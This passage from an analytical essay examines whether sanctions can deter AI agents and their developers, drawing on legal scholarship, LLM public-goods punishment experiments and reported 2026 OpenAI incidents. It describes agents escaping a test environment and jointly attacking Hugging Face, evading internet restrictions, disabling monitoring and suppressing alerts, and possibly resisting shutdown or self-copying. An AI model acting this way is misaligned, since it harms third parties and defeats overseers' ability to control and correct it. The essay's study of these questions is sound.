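A more general objection is that theories of government presuppose people of comparable mental ability. Hart acknowledged that people differ even more in intellect than in strength, but assumed that no individual could dominate the others for long without help. A much more capable AI system might make that assumption false. Legal procedures also depend on people understanding one another. A judge has to understand what a defendant did, an inspector has to recognise a suspicious account book, and parties to a contract have to know roughly what they are agreeing to. If one party can think of strategies that the others could not understand even after the event, notions such as breach, consent and evidence may stop working, whatever the payoffs are.

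Thompson argues that any system with a goal, however bizarre, has reason to pursue it with as few resources as possible, so it will respond to differences in the resources its options require. He points out that economists have applied similar reasoning to ants, termites and birds. Assadi cites the researcher Katja Grace, who argued that ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning pipes, and that people fail to trade with them mainly because they can't talk to them. Humans and AI systems can talk to each other, so on this view a gap in intelligence would not rule out a bargain.

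These replies show that a superior mind could respond to incentives, but humans would still have to set them. A beekeeper influences bees by moving their food, and the bees have no comparable way of managing the beekeeper. The ability to talk also helps a cleverer party deceive. Most American states let children cancel their contracts, to protect them from foolish bargains. Salib and Goldstein mention this as a reason not to give contract rights to AI systems that are still too easily fooled. When dealing with a much more capable system, humans would need such protection. Human judges would have to decide when a bargain was unfair, and they might need another AI system's help to understand the contract.

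## What has been observed of AI agents and their developers under rules

A sanction can deter a violator only if the enforcer can tell who broke the rule and the violator has something to lose. Both conditions usually hold for human offenders, who each have one body and want to keep their money and freedom. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks for a user with little supervision, may have no fixed identity and nothing to lose.

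Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that any of the usual ways of disciplining people who act for others carries over easily to AI agents. These are ending the relationship, legal penalties, and informal sanctions such as a bad reputation. AI agents do not by default value money or liberty, so a fine or a prison sentence takes away nothing they want, and they may not care about their reputation. A user can switch an agent off, but this is expensive if a business depends on it, and a capable agent might resist.

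Developers could try to build agents that care about things like money and freedom, but Kolt thinks this could backfire. An agent that values its own money has a reason to put its interests before the user's, and one that values its freedom has a reason to avoid being shut down. Many failures also come from incompetence. A customer-service agent that misstates a refund policy because the question is unfamiliar will not do better under threat of a fine.

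Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, are more hopeful. They argue that a penalty only has to make an agent's goal harder to reach, whatever the goal is. Agents already change their plans when a tool fails or a computer is slow, and nearly every goal requires computing power, which a court could confiscate. This answers Kolt only for agents with lasting goals. An agent that books a venue for a poetry reading would finish long before a court could take anything from it. An agent that runs a company for years has a budget to protect, but it also has more reason to resist being switched off.

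### Which agent to punish

Arbel and colleagues begin with a hypothetical case. A user lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults a system built on another company's model and works with a cluster of small open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI asks why the household has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the change.

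A court in this case might want to know which person or company was responsible, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. If it wanted to deter the agents themselves, it would need "thick" identity, meaning that it could sort them into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) puts the reason briefly: "Punishing Claude to deter Qwen would do no good." (Claude and Qwen are models from different developers.)

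Suppose one of the 18 copies gains 1 by breaking a rule, and the authorities, who cannot tell the copies apart, impose a loss of 10 on one chosen at random. If each copy cares only about its own task, the offender expects to lose 10/18, about 0.56, which is less than it gains, so it breaks the rule. If all 18 share a goal, the copies that escape punishment can carry on with it, and an innocent copy may confess to protect a more useful one. The authorities would then have to penalise the whole group. They therefore need to know what the agents want as well as what they did.

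Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity called an "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property and be sued, and a secure digital certificate would identify everything it did. The systems running an A-corp would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, since other systems might waste its assets or incur liability. Badly organised A-corps would run out of money, and in time those that survived would be coherent enough for fines to influence them.

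This could work well for contracts and purchases, where the other party can ask for the certificate. But a break-in requires no certificate, so an agent could carry one out without identifying its A-corp. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, and suggest imposing the rules at chokepoints such as access to computing power. The scheme then depends on the state being able to cut off that access.

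Present law mostly holds people and companies responsible for what AI systems do. O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that the law imposes duties on persons, so it is unclear how an AI agent could break it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026).

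Such rules remove an excuse, but somebody still has to connect the agent with a defendant. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a "legal attribution gap" between organisations whose agents deal with one another. The technical standards for these dealings can show that an agent exists and had permission to connect, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the authority to grant the permission.

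### Language models in punishment games

Researchers have repeated some laboratory experiments on punishment with language models as the players. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted a public-goods game that Gürerk and colleagues ran with people in 2006. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend a token to give another member one token or to take three away.

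This is a punishment effectiveness of 3, which was enough to raise contributions among people who could not retaliate. If all seven agents joined the group with sanctions, one that contributed nothing would gain about 15 tokens but lose 18 if each of the others punished it once. The agents could therefore easily afford to deter free riding.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 or less |
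|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 | Close to 0% by the end |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The most cooperative models hardly ever punished. Because the agents chose their own group, the experiment cannot show whether the threat of punishment was enough or these models would have contributed without it. Agents running o1-mini, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering, mostly avoided the group with sanctions. One wrote that nothing in the other group enforced cooperation, so it would earn most by contributing nothing. Agents running o3-mini at its medium setting always chose the group with sanctions and punished more, but their contributions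 stayed at about the same level throughout.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran these games in early 2025, with at most five runs per model, and newer models may play differently.

Two studies from 2026 compared games with and without punishment, which is a better test of whether punishment works. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The agents played in groups of four for ten rounds, under rules for which a large set of human results already existed. Punishment raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20 but lowered the models' by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

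*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found something similar with a wider range of models. In four of the nine models where the comparison was possible, costly punishment reduced contributions, the opposite of its effect on people. The agents understood that they could punish and did so. First-round contributions were close to human ones in eight of eleven models, so an experimenter who watched only that round would have missed the difference.

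Teo suggests that the models recall how people typically behave in similar games instead of working out what to do in the current one. His agents cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, as the theory of repeated games predicts, but they did not defect in the last round even when they knew it was the last. If he is right, such an agent might ignore a penalty that would make a violation unprofitable, because it does not compare the penalty with the gain. The evidence is mixed, though. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso of 25 models, which did defect in the last round. Teo's paper is a working draft about one family of fairly small models.

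Agents may also reject laws that would save their group, even when enforcement is certain. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a simulated fishery and could propose laws as computer code, including penalties for excessive catches and the expulsion of members. The software carried out any law that passed, so violators could not resist. Self-government helped the agents survive when there were plenty of fish. When there were too few for all five, the agents wrote laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but then rejected those laws in a vote.

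A response to sanctions in a game does not show that sanctions would deter the same model outside it. The tokens are numbers in a prompt, and an agent has no use for them once the game ends. A model's training data may also describe hundreds of similar experiments. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models change their decisions as legal penalties change, but it has the same limitation. Conversely, a model that ignores a loss of three tokens might still respond to losing the computing power it needs for a long project. These games also gave the agents no way to hide a violation or prevent punishment.

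### Breaches by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and announced this the next day. Identifying the company responsible therefore took about a week, and OpenAI did it itself, with access to records that no police force had.

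Identifying the agents was harder. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) noted in November that the public still did not know exactly which models had taken part. OpenAI had said they included GPT-5.6 and a more capable, unreleased model.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

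Strategies that deal with violators one at a time, like that of Kleiman's parking warden, fail if the violators organise. Hundreds of these agents organised within days, without any person arranging it. However, METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scoring them, so the attack is not evidence that agents will band together against an authority that tries to punish them. The count also doesn't explain why about 500 others stayed out.

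Other breaches took longer to become public. According to IBTimes UK's *California sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The Associated Press reported only in late September, after OpenAI disclosed it, that agents had probed American government sites during the summer.

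California says OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô also reports an allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the cases (*California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, 2026). If so, outsiders knew about at most a third of them.

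An enforcer that learns about breaches from the violator has to be careful about punishing reported breaches, because doing so can discourage reporting. Suppose a company would lose 10 by reporting an incident, and the authorities have a one-in-ten chance of discovering it otherwise. The company does better to stay silent unless the penalty for a concealed incident is above 100. Subpoenas and outside inspections reduce this problem by making discovery more likely.

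### Sanctions against developers

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued the company on 16 November, about four months after an attack that lasted two and a half days. The state alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, saying that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

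The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. The other remedies probably matter more. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, monitor its models and test them in secure environments.

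California sued OpenAI even though the state has a lot to lose from a quarrel with its AI companies. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. In the deterrence model, this dependence raises c, the enforcer's cost of acting, though Bonta is separately elected and does not have to balance the budget.

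At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm they say its chatbot has done to users, the Associated Press reports. British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Florida's complaint accuses the chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*. An executive may find a lawsuit that threatens him personally harder to ignore than damages his company can treat as a business expense.

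The European Union can impose much larger fines. Since August 2026, Article 101 of its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. If breaking the rules would save that provider €400 million, the maximum fine would deter it, by Becker's inequality, only if it put the chance of having to pay at two in three or more. The Commission can also fine a company that withholds documents or refuses access to a model for evaluation, which makes it harder to avoid detection by refusing to cooperate.

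American federal enforcement is less developed. In September, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an industry-wide investigation, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). An investigation can uncover information and lead to a case, but it does not itself impose a penalty.

In the same month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the promises in court. An auditor could tell customers and rivals if a signatory broke its promises. As in Hadfield and Weingast's model, this would help only if customers or investors were willing to boycott the company. Each signatory would still be tempted to cut corners if it thought its rivals were doing so.

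### Stopping a system without deterring it

In all these lawsuits, the law acts on companies and people. OpenAI has money to lose, managers who must answer a subpoena, and offices in the state that is suing it. It can contest a penalty, but it cannot realistically defeat the state by force. Its response shows that legal and public pressure can influence a developer, although the company also had its own reasons to stop agents it could not control.

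OpenAI contained the agents involved in the July attack. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that in September, after an agent in training evaded internet restrictions, OpenAI stopped the affected training run and paused much of the work involving its most capable models. Stopping a system prevents it from doing more harm, and retraining it may change what it does next, even if the system fears nothing. These incidents don't show deterrence, which would require evidence that agents avoided a violation because they expected a penalty.

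They also do not show what would happen if an agent could successfully resist a penalty. The closest evidence concerns monitoring. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The next month, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Disabling monitoring makes an agent harder to catch, but these agents were not necessarily better able to resist a penalty, because OpenAI still controlled the computers and could pause its systems.

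That control could disappear if a system could move elsewhere. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 report by Anthropic on whether AI models can copy themselves without access to a data centre. The developer of an escaped system could still be sued, but might no longer be able to carry out a court order to switch it off.
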